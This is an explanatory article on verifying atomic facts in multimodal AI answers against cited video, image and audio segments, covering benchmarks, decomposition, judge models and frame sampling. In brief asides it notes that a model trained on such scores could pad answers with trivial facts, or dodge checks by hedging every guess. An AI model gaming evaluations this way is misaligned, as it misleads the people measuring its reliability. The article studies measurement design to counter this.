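# Checking the atomic facts in multimodal model outputs against image, video and audio evidence

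## What it means for a picture or recording to support a claim

Multimodal models are AI systems that take in images, video or sound as well as text. Many also cite evidence for their answers, such as a web video, a region of a page or a few seconds of a recording, but this evidence does not always support the answer. To test whether it does, researchers split the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make one checkable assertion. They then check whether the cited segment, meaning the image or the span of video or audio used as evidence, supports each fact.

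Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this check into the MuRGAt benchmark in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. A model answers questions about videos and must attach a timestamped citation to every statement that a viewer could verify. In one example answer, the sentence "The video explicitly defines the convention that 'repulsive forces are positive' on the ..." has two citations, one to the audio from 0:42 to 0:46 and one to the frame at 0:45.

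The check first removes sentences that report nothing a viewer could see or hear. It keeps this sentence but drops the answer's closing "Therefore" sentence, which is reasoning. Decomposition then splits the remaining sentence into two atomic facts, and each inherits both citations. Finally, a model called the judge compares each fact with a segment of the media and returns a verdict.

| Atomic fact | Audio, 0:42–0:46 | Frame, 0:45 | Both segments together |
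|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsive forces are positive | Contributes | Contributes | Supported |
| A convention is defined | Enough alone | Unnecessary | Supported |

Both facts pass, but the extra frame lowers the sentence's citation precision (the share of cited segments that help support their fact) to 0.75. If the model had cited a moment before the lecturer mentioned forces, the answer would read just as well, but neither fact would have any evidence to support it.

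### Supported, contradicted, missing

*Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) defines three verdicts for a photograph P and a sentence H. The photograph supports, or entails, H if it gives enough evidence to conclude that H is true (P ⊨ H). It contradicts H if it gives enough evidence to conclude that H is false (P ⊨ ¬H). Otherwise the verdict is neutral, which means that H may be true or false and the photograph does not give enough evidence to tell which. Nothing in these definitions depends on P being a photograph, so they also apply to a span of video or sound.

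*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) gives examples for images. A photograph of a crowd with assorted flags supports the claim "a bunch of people display different flags". A photograph of people standing still contradicts the claim that they are running a marathon. A picture of a man cooking is neutral on whether he is making dumplings, because nobody can make out what is in the pan. For sound, *Audio Entailment* (Deshmukh, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a recording of someone quickly flipping the pages of a book. The recording supports the statement that a person is moving the pages of a book or paper, but is neutral on whether the person is organising documents, since rustling does not reveal a purpose. The paper labels "a person is typing on a computer keyboard" as contradicted. The recording shows only that the sound is paper, so this label assumes that nobody was typing out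 of earshot.

The logical symbols suggest a stricter standard than these datasets apply. Deshmukh and colleagues count a recording as support if a typical listener would infer that the sentence is most likely true, wording that comes from research on text. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) quotes the guidelines for the first contest in that field, which likewise told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. A standard based on what a typical person would infer leaves borderline cases. Do and colleagues had three of their group independently label the same 100 image-sentence pairs. All three agreed on 54 pairs, and two agreed on another 45. They traced the ambiguity mainly to emotions that the viewer must read from a face, matters of taste, and loose terms such as "crowded".

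A segment can contain everything a fact mentions and still fail to support it. *OmniHalluc-L* (2026) tests for this with pairs of claims about long videos. One claim in each pair is correct, and the other ties the same evidence to the wrong speaker, scene, moment or modality (such as picture or sound). A model earns credit only if it accepts the correct claim and rejects the other. It receives the two claims separately and is not told that they form a pair.

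Many checks use fewer than three labels. The judge in MuRGAt answers yes or no, and "no" covers both media that contradict the fact and media that lack the necessary information. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, used finer labels that separate these cases. They collected 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos, and had three judge models sort them. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support, depending on the judge and the subject area. Contradictions made up only 4.1% to 18.9% of those unsupported claims. Most of the rest either added a detail that the judges could not find in the evidence, such as an exact date, or exaggerated what the video conveyed.

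### Support and truth

A verdict describes how a fact relates to its evidence, which is separate from whether the fact is true in the world. For a statement s and a source P, the test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) is whether an ordinary hearer would agree that "according to P, s". The test does not judge whether s is factual, and it leaves the quality of the source to other measures. This wording helps with the running example, where whether repulsive forces count as positive depends on a sign convention. Another teacher could choose the opposite convention, so the fact has no settled truth value on its own, but it does hold according to this video.

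A claim can be true even when the evidence cited for it doesn't fully support it. In another example from Wan and colleagues, two models report how a man introduces a song called "Song to You". Gemini 2.5 Flash cites the audio from 0:06 to 0:07 and passes. Gemini 3 Pro cites only 0:06 and fails, because the utterance lasts about a second and a half and the citation covers only its start. The verdict is harsh, since a viewer who started there and kept listening would hear the whole line, but it is correct for the segment cited. Other mismatches are more serious. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about documents and found that all of them scored lower on a stricter measure, which counts the cited source region as well as the answer, than on answer accuracy alone. The leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 76.0 on the stricter measure.

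Evidence can support an atomic fact that is false. Suppose an official says "nobody should assume the bridge is safe" and someone trims the recording to its last four words. The clip supports the fact that the official called the bridge safe, and a judge with only the clip would be right to mark it as supported. The judge would need the full recording or another source to catch the error.

The definitions also assume that the evidence is consistent. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume, for their method of checking text, that pieces of information in the source do not conflict. Video can easily violate this assumption. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello point out that the picture may contradict the spoken words, in which case the same clip supports two opposite verdicts.

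### Input, citation and later retrieval

A verdict depends on both the fact and the evidence used to check it, so changing the evidence can change the verdict. The broadest evidence within the model's own material is the whole input, which is everything the model received before it answered. Checking against the input shows whether the model made something up. *Open-OmniCoach* (2026), which concerns agents that work through video step by step, checks audio claims against audio, visual claims against frames, and claims that link the two against both, always using the media available at the current step. *CRAFT* (2026), a system for answering questions from video, ties each atomic claim from the start to one source video, a timestamp and a modality, so that the claim can later be checked against a specific piece of evidence.

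Checking against only the cited segments, as MuRGAt does, is narrower. The convention about forces might appear on screen two minutes into the video, not near 0:45. The input would then support the fact, but the citation would fail because a user who followed it would not find the evidence. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) scores both kinds of support for systems that write from retrieved text, images, audio and video. One measure in its framework, MiRAGE (several unrelated works share the name), compares each fact with all the relevant documents on a topic, and another compares it only with the documents its sentence cites.

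A checker can also search for new material after the model has answered. *MiniVer-V* (2026) does this for claims about short videos, and also uses evidence from the video itself. It searches the web twice, first with the text of the claim and then with the same text plus terms such as "fact check" or "debunk". It leaves out the video's title because the annotators wrote the claims after watching the videos and the titles often repeated them, so the checker would have been comparing a claim with a near-copy of itself. Retrieved material comes closest to testing whether a claim is true, since it can show that a clip is misleading, but it is a poor guide to the quality of a citation. For example, a textbook with the opposite sign convention would contradict "repulsive forces are positive" without making the model's citation any worse.

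Whether a claim counts as supported depends on the form of the evidence as well as its extent. The judges in the YouTube audit read transcripts, titles and descriptions but did not see the videos. To measure the effect of this, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello took a subsample in which half the claims had been judged supported and gave one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the video as well. Of the 997 claims that were successfully processed, 62.6% were now judged supported, about 125 more than before. The wording of the claims had not changed, but some of the evidence missing from the text was visible on screen.

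### A model as judge

Having people give these verdicts is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each short biography that human annotators checked against Wikipedia, and estimated that checking 6,500 would cost $26,000. They therefore built an automatic version, which retrieves passages for each atomic fact and uses a language model to decide whether the passages support it. Its estimate of the overall score came within 2% of the human one. Judging a fact is easier than writing the original answer, since it only requires comparing one short statement with evidence that has already been retrieved.

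A judge of video or sound needs the media and an instruction on what to look or listen for. *Omni-Judge* (2026) provides an example from a related task, rating videos generated from text prompts. For each criterion, the judge receives a written instruction and only the modalities it needs. It gets sound alone to rate audio quality, and both sound and picture to rate whether the two are in sync. In MuRGAt, the judge receives the atomic fact and the cited segments.

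A judge model's verdict is an estimate of what a careful person would conclude. In the YouTube audit, the three judges agreed with human annotators on 80.4% to 95.0% of the claims in two samples. They also disagreed with each other on the same claims and transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as the other two judges, mostly because it was more likely to call a claim overstated. A reported share of unsupported facts therefore means little unless the judge is named.

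### History

The question came out of research on text. In 2005 Dagan and colleagues defined textual entailment as a relation that holds when a typical person, given a text, would infer that a second statement is true. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), later rounds of their contest, in 2008 and 2009, added contradiction. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, replaced the text with a photograph, and their longer 2019 paper describes the resulting dataset, SNLI-VE, in full. They made its roughly 565,000 pairs by replacing each caption in an existing collection of captions and labelled statements with the photograph it described. A photograph shows more than its caption mentions, so many statements that were neutral given the caption were entailed or contradicted by the photograph. Do and colleagues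 put the error rate among neutral labels at about 31%, and *e-ViL* (2021) reports that relabelling changed 39% of the neutral labels in the validation and test sets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *VIOLIN*, used video instead, with 95,322 pairs of a subtitled clip and a statement, and labelled each statement as either entailed or contradicted, with no neutral option.

These datasets came with the statements already written. FActScore (2023) instead broke a model's own long answer into atomic facts, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FaithScore soon applied the method to images. Citations to media came later. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that write with evidence, found that 96% of studies cited text and that other kinds of evidence remained largely unexplored. MiRAGE appeared that year and MuRGAt in 2026.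 *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) contrasts MuRGAt with two other multimodal citation benchmarks, MCiteBench and MAVIS, in which a model picks its citations from a small, prepared pool of candidates. MuRGAt provides no such pool, so the model has to find the right seconds of video or audio itself.

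## Splitting an answer into facts that can be checked

The judge in a check like MuRGAt's receives short statements that another model extracted from the answer, rather than the original text. An extraction mistake can therefore make the judge reject a good answer or accept a false claim. The extracting model first drops sentences that no recording could confirm and replaces words such as "he" with what they refer to. It then splits the remaining text into atomic facts and attaches the citations from the original sentence to each fact.

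### One sentence through the four steps

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about a concert video like this:

"A singer with long dreadlocks walks on stage (visual, 0:02). He wears a pink shirt and a black vest (visual, 0:06) and calls the song 'Song to You' (audio, 0:06–0:07). Therefore, option B is correct."

The first step drops the last sentence, which is a conclusion. Wan and colleagues also drop opinions and general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. They keep specific claims about the recording, including claims that something is absent. Checkable sentences without a citation don't reach the judge either, because it would have no evidence to check them against, but they lower the answer's coverage.

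The second step, decontextualisation, turns "He" into "The singer". The rewriting model may use only information from earlier in the answer. If a later sentence named the man as Jeff, this sentence would still say "the singer", since the frame at 0:06 may not show his name. The model must also choose the shortest noun phrase that is clear enough, because "the singer with long dreadlocks" would add a claim about his hair to a fact about his shirt.

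The third step splits the sentence into facts, and Wan and colleagues ask for a separate fact for every property and every action, so the shirt and the vest go into different facts. The last step attaches the citations to these facts, and the result depends on where the model placed them in its answer.

| Atomic fact | Citations as written above | If both citations stood at the end |
|---|---|---|
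| The singer wears a pink shirt | Frame, 0:06 | Frame, 0:06; audio, 0:06–0:07 |
| The singer wears a black vest | Frame, 0:06 | Frame, 0:06; audio, 0:06–0:07 |
| The singer calls the song "Song to You" | Audio, 0:06–0:07 | Frame, 0:06; audio, 0:06–0:07 |

A citation placed next to a claim applies only to that claim, while citations clustered at the end of a sentence all apply to every fact in it. Citation recall is the same in both cases because the judge considers a fact's citations together, but citation precision differs. In the right-hand column, three of the six pairings of fact and citation contribute nothing (sound does not reveal the colour of a shirt, for example), so precision falls from 1.0 to 0.5 although the model cited the same evidence.

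Wan and colleagues defend the rule using 600 annotated sentences, of which only 89 had more than one citation. In 71 of those 89, the citations were clustered at the end, and human annotators also assigned the full set to every fact each time. This is good evidence about how to interpret the models' citations, but it does not show that every cited segment was useful for every fact. In the paper's own example about repulsive forces, one of the two facts did not need the extra frame.

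The paper also argues that the rule doesn't affect the ranking of models, because all of them usually cluster their citations when they give several. But clustered citations appear in about 21% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sentences and only about 4% of the two Qwen models' sentences, so any loss of precision mostly affects Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Martin and colleagues use the same rule in their MiRAGE framework, where citations point to whole documents or videos. For MuRGAt's finer citations, Gemini 3 Pro copied the list correctly for 86.4% of facts. This test counts a fact's list as correct only if it is identical to the sentence's, so a model that divided the citations properly in the concert example would lose points. Only 18 of the 600 sentences had that form, however.

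### Deciding what is checkable

Leaving opinions among the claims to be judged adds noise to the score. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) shows two labelled examples from an existing set of image descriptions. The claim that a photograph of baseball players "captures the camaraderie and teamwork among the players" is labelled false, while the claim that a dining scene has a "cozy and inviting atmosphere" is labelled true. Nothing in either picture settles whether the claim is true.

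Wan and colleagues tested how well models identify checkable sentences, using 580 sentences labeled by humans. The models saw each sentence without the video and judged whether it was checkable. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on checkable sentences and its accuracy on the others. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 84.2% when it had to give its reasoning in a structured format before the verdict and 79.0% with a plain yes-or-no prompt. GPT-5.2 reached 83.9%, and the lowest result was 68.8%, from Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

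Small differences between these scores mean little because the annotators classed only 37 sentences as not checkable. If those are all the negative examples in the test, classifying one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by about 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

The model's 84.2% isn't comparable to the 73.7% rate at which the human annotators agreed with each other, so it doesn't show that the model outperforms people. The annotators judged single facts, while the 84.2% is for whole sentences, and a sentence counts as checkable if any part of it is. On single facts, Gemini 3 Pro's best score was 81.7%. The human figure also measures plain agreement rather than balanced accuracy.

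Wan and colleagues kept every fact that at least one annotator had marked as checkable, because they found that most disagreements came from one person missing a subtle claim. This preserved 216 facts that a rule requiring agreement would have discarded. The model's score therefore measures how closely it follows a generous reading of "checkable". The annotators disagreed about whether a fact was checkable for about a quarter of the facts. They agreed more often, 86.1% of the time, on the next question, whether the cited segments supported a fact.

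The automatic version of MuRGAt filters whole sentences because this takes much less compute and produces similar scores. Reasoning can therefore pass the filter when it shares a sentence with an observation. For example, "The man raises his hand, so option B is correct" passes because it describes a visible action. Splitting may then produce the fact "option B is correct", which no frame can support, so the answer loses points for the kind of statement the filter is meant to remove.

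### Testing the split

Wan and colleagues tested decomposition by comparing model output with human-approved lists of facts for 635 examples. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with an F1 of 81.8. All five models did best when they worked on one sentence at a time and rewrote it before splitting it.

| Model | One sentence, rewrite then split | No rewriting | Rewrite and split in one pass | Whole response, rewrite then split |
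|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.0 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.3 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 74.0 |

How much it helps to work in small pieces depends on the model. GPT-5.2 lost about eight points when it had to do both jobs in one pass or handle the whole response, while Gemini 3 Pro lost three points or fewer.

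The F1 in this table measures word overlap between the model's facts and the human-approved facts. To calculate precision, the test pairs each model fact with the human-approved fact that overlaps it most, then averages the overlaps. Recall is the same calculation starting from the human-approved facts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Word overlap is a weak guide to whether a split is good. "The boy chases the dog" and "The dog chases the boy" contain the same words, so they match perfectly. "The boy runs after the dog" means the same as the first sentence but scores only 0.73 against it. Failing to split also lowers the score surprisingly little. If the human list contains "The singer wears a pink shirt" and "The singer wears a black vest", a model that returns "The singer wears a pink shirt and a black vest" has split nothing and still scores 0.75. That is 75 on the table's scale,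 about seven points below the best model.

Part of the decontextualisation result also follows from how the measure works. The human-approved facts already have their pronouns resolved, so a model that leaves "he" in place matches fewer words, even if the judge could have resolved the pronoun. Gemini 3 Pro may have a further advantage because it drafted the lists that the annotators then corrected.

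A better test is whether the original sentence entails each extracted fact, which would catch the boy and the dog changing places. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) applied such a test to five sets of facts extracted by different methods from the same machine-written biographies. Between 95.7% and 96.8% of the facts in each set followed from the text. The methods were almost equally good by this standard, but they produced very different factuality scores for the same biographies. A fact can follow from its sentence and still be too vague to check or too trivial to be worth checking.

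### FaithScore, the early version for images

*FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a filter and a splitter for answers about still images. Its filter works on smaller pieces than MuRGAt's. It cuts the answer at its punctuation marks, and ChatGPT labels each piece as descriptive (an objective description of the image) or analytical (interpretation or outside knowledge). In "The image features a white bird, which is likely a swan", the first piece is descriptive and the second is analytical. The same method would cut the sentence about the raised hand at its comma and could keep the first half while discarding the second.

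In 180 annotated answers, nearly half of the 1,382 pieces were analytical. The share was low for questions that required description and high for those that required reasoning, so the score would partly reflect the type of question if analytical pieces were not filtered out. ChatGPT matched the majority human label for 90.7% of the pieces, and the open model LLaMA-7B for 69.8%. Agreement among the three annotators was 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

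Even so, description and analysis can be hard to tell apart in the paper's examples. The paper labels students "focused on their tasks" as description but a boy's "focus and determination" as analysis.

ChatGPT then splits the descriptive pieces into facts of five types: entities, relations, colours, counts and other attributes. "A red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" yields two entities (a couch, a cat), one relation (the cat is lying on the couch), one colour (the couch is red) and one other attribute (it is velvet). The types let a user see what kind of mistake a model makes. The facts also cover far more of the answer than earlier methods did, with an average of 11.3 per annotated answer, compared with 2.4 objects found by CHAIR, an older measure that looks only for a limited range of objects.

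Jing and colleagues checked 100 examples and found that ChatGPT had invented 2% of the facts while splitting the answers. ChatGPT can also repeat a fact, as when it produced "There are two suitcases" twice from a sentence about two black suitcases, so a correct count would earn credit twice.

### How small a fact should be

FaithScore's facts are very small, and many are hard to get wrong. One of the paper's examples, a description of people on a country road, breaks into 15 facts, including "There is a person", "There are others" and "Others are walking". Facts like these can outweigh a serious error in the score. Suppose an answer says that a boy is handing a girl a red ball, when in the picture she is handing it to him. The boy, the girl, the ball and its colour all pass, and only the relation fails. The answer scores 80% although its main claim is false, and it would score 100% if the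 splitter left out the relation.

The choice of unit can change how models rank. Jing and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, in which a descriptive piece fails if it contains any hallucination. Among six models tested on 1,000 images, LLaVA ranked second when they counted facts and fourth when they counted pieces, while mPLUG-Owl rose from fourth to second.

Units that are too large also cause problems. Martin and colleagues point out that a check on whole sentences fails a sentence with several claims if any one of them lacks support, so it favours unnatural prose with one claim per sentence. A more lenient judge overlooks a false detail because most of the text is right.

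*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) measured this second problem with HallDetect, a system for text. A language model extracts claims from a summary, and a small classifier compares each claim with source passages of five sizes, from the whole document down to a sixteenth of it. A claim's score is the highest probability that any passage entails it, minus the highest probability that any passage contradicts it. The system flags the summary if any claim scores zero or less.

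When the same classifier compared each whole news summary with the whole article, it caught 51.7% of the unfaithful summaries. HallDetect caught at least 96.1% with each of three language models extracting the claims. Splitting does not account for all of this gain, because HallDetect also searched smaller passages and marked a summary unfaithful if it found even one bad claim. Its precision was lower, at 58.0% to 64.3%, compared with 83.3% for the classifier on whole summaries.

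#### Adding context back

Small facts also lose the context that identifies who or what they describe. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If the fact is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal", a document about someone else with that name can support it. Language models tend to merge people with similar names, so a check that doesn't establish which person a fact describes will miss a common error.

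Gunjal and Durrett therefore argue that the right unit is a "molecular" fact, which adds just enough context to an atomic one. They set two conditions for rewriting a claim c as a standalone statement m. The first is that m must mean by itself what c means in the answer. The second is that m should add as little as possible. To make this precise, they write E(m) for the set of documents that fully support m, and choose the rewriting for which this set is largest:

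m* = argmax |E(m)|, taken over all rewritings m that meet the first condition.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is specific enough to meet the first condition. Adding her date of birth and her club would violate the second, because a document could confirm the medal without mentioning either.

They then measured the harm from adding too much context. They extracted atomic facts from 812 claims in ChatGPT's answers and had a model add context to each fact. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". They then generated articles that supported the other facts in the answer but left out one of the added details, such as the album being a compilation. If the original fact passed against such an article and the rewritten one failed, the added context might have caused the failure.

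This happened to 13.4% of claims with a simple rewriting prompt and to 3.9% with a more restrictive one. Gunjal and Durrett checked these cases by hand and confirmed that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively. Averaged across the two prompts, about 6% of claims could fail because of a detail that the splitter had moved into them. At that rate, an answer with 15 claims would often contain at least one such claim.

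Video and sound carry another risk, because the context added to a fact may come from a different modality than the cited evidence. In a scene with several men, "the man in the red jacket says hello" is clearer than "the man says hello", but it can't pass if the citation is to audio alone, because the recording doesn't reveal what anyone is wearing. Favoring the shortest sufficient noun, as MuRGAt does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it when only a visual detail distinguishes two speakers.

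#### Keeping the fact and its context apart

Wanner and colleagues replied that merging a fact with its context causes the problem. In their example, a sentence about an influential director of the 1930s yields the fact "He was a director". Adding the context turns this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false because of the date, even though the fact to be checked was only that he was a director. Their method, DnDScore, gives the judge both versions and asks it to verify the short fact, using the longer version only to interpret it.

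This was tested on biographies written by 12 language models. The texts and the reference source stayed the same, and only how the facts were prepared and the form of the question changed.

| How the facts were prepared | Score when the judge sees one statement | Score when it sees the fact and its context |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | 44.6% | 61.5% |
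| Both in one pass | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The biographies are equally accurate in every row, so a higher score here does not mean a better method. The lowest score is low because the judge can't confirm "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. The highest score may be partly inflated, because when context is added before the split, the splitter can turn the same background detail into a new fact for every sentence. Wanner and colleagues show "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" appearing twice this way. MuRGAt adds context before splitting too, so its limits on added context also help prevent double counting.

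#### Filtering out trivial facts

A different remedy is to keep the facts small and discard the useless ones. Splitting a sentence about Liam Neeson's career produces "Schindler's List is a film", and one method that Wanner and colleagues tried added that the mid-1990s "refers to the years around 1995". *Core* (2024) showed that popular factuality measures often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It introduced a filter that keeps only distinct and informative facts, which made the scores harder to inflate with such text.

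The filter matters less for ordinary text. When Wanner and colleagues applied it to the biographies, it removed between 38% and 52% of the facts, but no average score moved by more than four points. Trivial facts are a bigger problem when someone trains a model to raise its score, because the model can learn to pad its answers with statements that always pass.

The newer multimodal checks mostly keep facts small. MuRGAt splits a description of music as "lyrical and flowing" into two facts, and Martin and colleagues split each sentence into claims that make sense on their own. Both add context to a fact before giving it to the judge, but neither gives the judge the two separate versions that Wanner and colleagues recommend.

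### When extraction changes the claim

A splitter can produce facts of the right size and still pass the judge a claim that the model did not make. The clearest cases involve hedges such as "likely" and "appears to be". Three systems would each treat the bird from the FaithScore example differently.

| System | What the judge would receive |
|---|---|
| FaithScore | Nothing, because the hedged clause counts as analysis |
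| HallDetect | The claim that the bird "is likely a swan", with the hedge intact |
| IntroConformal | "The bird is a swan" |

If the bird is a goose, the three systems treat the same sentence differently. FaithScore imposes no penalty. HallDetect handles only text, so its classifier has to decide whether a description of a goose contradicts "likely a swan". IntroConformal records an error.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues instruct their splitter to restate hedged claims as direct assertions. There is a reasonable case for this, since direct assertions are easier to label consistently and a model could otherwise escape the check by adding "possibly" to every guess. But it means that a cautious model and an overconfident one receive the same penalty for the same mistake. The rule can also turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. For example, a photograph of a man with closed eyes supports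 "he appears to be asleep", but it does not establish that he is asleep.

HallDetect takes the opposite approach and has the extracting model copy each claim exactly, even if it looks implausible or wrong. Oukelmoun and colleagues worry that the model might otherwise correct errors without flagging them. If an answer dates the first moon landing to 1996, the model might write 1969 when extracting the claim, and the judge would then approve a statement that the answer never contained.

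Copied sentences keep their pronouns, which Oukelmoun and colleagues name as the main bottleneck in their system. Once "she" is separated from the name it refers to, the classifier may report a contradiction that does not exist. They did not compare copied claims with rewritten ones, so the benefit of copying is plausible but unmeasured. HallDetect also extracts at most ten claims from an answer. That is enough for a short summary, but the responses in MuRGAt's annotated set contained 25.6 facts on average.

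MuRGAt falls between these approaches. Its splitter is instructed to preserve technical terms, formulas and values exactly, but has no rule about hedges. It is also instructed to remove phrases about the medium, such as "the video shows" and "the narrator states". Removing "the video shows" is usually harmless, but "the narrator states" can be part of the claim. For example, "The narrator states that the bridge is safe" becomes "The bridge is safe", which a judge could reject if the video shows cracks in the bridge, even though the answer reported the narrator's statement correctly.

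## Choosing the stretch of video, image or sound to check against

Once the facts are ready, the checker can give the judge the seconds that the answer cites, the whole recording, or segments that a new search finds. It also has to convert this evidence into a form the judge can process.

### What reaches the judge

A judge model rarely receives a complete video. Software takes still frames at regular intervals, shrinks them and passes them to the model as images, with or without the sound. *How does Gemini process videos?* quotes Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini, the model family that judges citations in MuRGAt. Gemini received one frame per second and a single channel of sound, and Google warned that details of fast action might be lost. One frame per second was still the default in September 2026, but by then Google also offered a mode in which the model moves along the timeline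 and loads only the frames, sound and transcript it needs.

Martin and colleagues tested judge models at half that rate, one frame every two seconds. They also shrank each frame to the pixel count of a 256-by-256 square, about a thirtieth of a full high-definition frame. Lettering 40 pixels high in the original would shrink to fewer than 10. Their main results on video come from Qwen3.5, which processes images and text but no sound, so a fact that depends on speech has little chance of passing unless the words also appear on screen. The judges in the YouTube audit, by contrast, could read the speech but not see the picture.

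Sampling can affect a verdict. Suppose an answer says that a warning lamp flashes, and the lamp is lit for one second, from 4.3 to 5.3 seconds into the clip.

| Frames per second | Frames around the flash (seconds) | Frames with the lamp lit | Chance of catching a one-second event that starts at a random moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4, 8 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 4, 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 100% |
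| 2 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 2 | 100% |

At 0.5 frames per second, the lamp is dark in both nearby frames and the judge rejects a true claim. If the lamp had come on 0.8 seconds later, the frame at 6 seconds would have shown it lit. In general, the chance that at least one frame falls within an event is the event's length in seconds multiplied by the frame rate, up to a maximum of 1. The gap between frames also lets some false claims pass, such as "The lamp stays dark throughout", because the lamp is dark in every frame the judge receives.

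One frame may not be enough. A lamp that is lit in a single frame could be steady or flashing, and a still of a raised hand doesn't show whether the hand is going up or down.

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions whose answers depend on brief events. They timed 609 of these events, and 87.7% lasted a second or less. The best of the 34 models they tested, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, and most open models scored below 25%. Sampling more frames per second helped some models, but many errors remained on questions that human reviewers thought could be answered from the sampled frames. The scores are low partly by design, because the benchmark selects for brief events and counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model chooses it under several different orderings of the options.

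*Time Blindness* (2025) tests an extreme case, using videos whose content is visible only as change from frame to frame. Three people identified the content 95.6% of the time at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and never at 1. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every rate. The videos are artificial and the models are old, but the result suggests that the frame rate doesn't explain every missed event.

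### The cited span, the whole file or a new search

| Evidence | Errors it catches | Errors it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The exact cited span | Wrong timestamps, and citations to the picture for something only audible | Rejects facts whose evidence starts or ends just outside the span, or depends on earlier context |
| The whole cited file | Details that appear nowhere in the file | Accepts wrong timestamps, and may miss short events in long recordings |
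| Segments from a new search | Details for which a good search finds no support | Rejects supported facts when the search fails, and accepts facts with bad citations |

The exact span is the right evidence for judging a citation, but verdicts can be unclear at its edges. Wan and colleagues checked 50 of their automatic verdicts by hand and agreed with 47. The other three were borderline cases with unclear time boundaries, such as speech that ran across two cited segments. A checker could allow for rounding by adding a second of media on each side. The model that cited only 0:06 for "Song to You" would then pass, but so would a citation that points to the wrong second.

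A short span also makes it easier to judge a fact about a distinct event. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested how well models keep track of events in simple videos. In a bouncing-ball task, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6% when a model received three frames for each event instead of the full video. The researchers knew where every event was, and a correct citation gives a judge similar help. But the method doesn't suit facts about a lasting state, because it removes the frames between events, which a judge needs to confirm, for example, that a machine is still in the same mode.

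Some facts can only be checked against the whole file. A four-second clip cannot support "nobody mentions the price", even if nobody mentions it in the clip. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture statements such as "There is no information on the location of the fire in the videos". To support that statement, a judge would have to search all the videos and find no information on the fire's location.

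Processing a whole video takes far more tokens (units of model input) than processing a short span. At the rate of roughly 300 tokens per second given in *How does Gemini process videos?*, a two-second span takes 600 tokens and a ten-minute video takes 180,000. Checking an answer with 25 facts would take about 15,000 tokens if the judge received only a two-second span for each fact, but 4.5 million if it received the full video each time. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists 70 tokens per frame for some models, compared with 258 in the older figures, which would cut the total by more than half. Liu and colleagues also found in the *Moment-Video* tests that models did worse on longer videos, possibly because brief evidence is harder to locate in them.

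A new search can avoid both the cost and the wrong timestamp. If an answer cites 0:45 for something that happens at 2:10, a search may find the later moment and show that the statement is true and only the citation is wrong. Wan and colleagues found some evidence that searching works better than naming a time directly, although they tested this on writing answers rather than checking them. They had Gemini 3 Flash write small programs that either stated timestamps or sent a description of the event to a search tool. On MuRGAt's combined citation score, the versions that searched got 76.4 and 74.2, against 74.3 and 70.9 for the matching versions that stated times. The gaps are small, and both come from the same benchmark.

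If the search misses the segment that supports a fact, the judge rejects that fact just as it would reject an invented one. Suppose an answer contains 100 facts and the recording supports 90 of them. If the search finds the right segment for 80% of those 90, a judge that makes no mistakes about the segments it receives accepts 72 facts and rejects 28. Only 10 of the rejected facts lack support in the recording. The other 18, almost two thirds of the rejections, are search failures.

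Returning more segments per fact makes it more likely that one is the right one, but also gives the judge more chances to accept something by mistake. A better safeguard is to have a person check a sample of the rejected facts against the whole file. In their audit, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello face a similar ambiguity when a cited video doesn't support a claim, because they can't tell whether Gemini retrieved an irrelevant video or misreported a relevant one.

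### Several segments, together or one at a time

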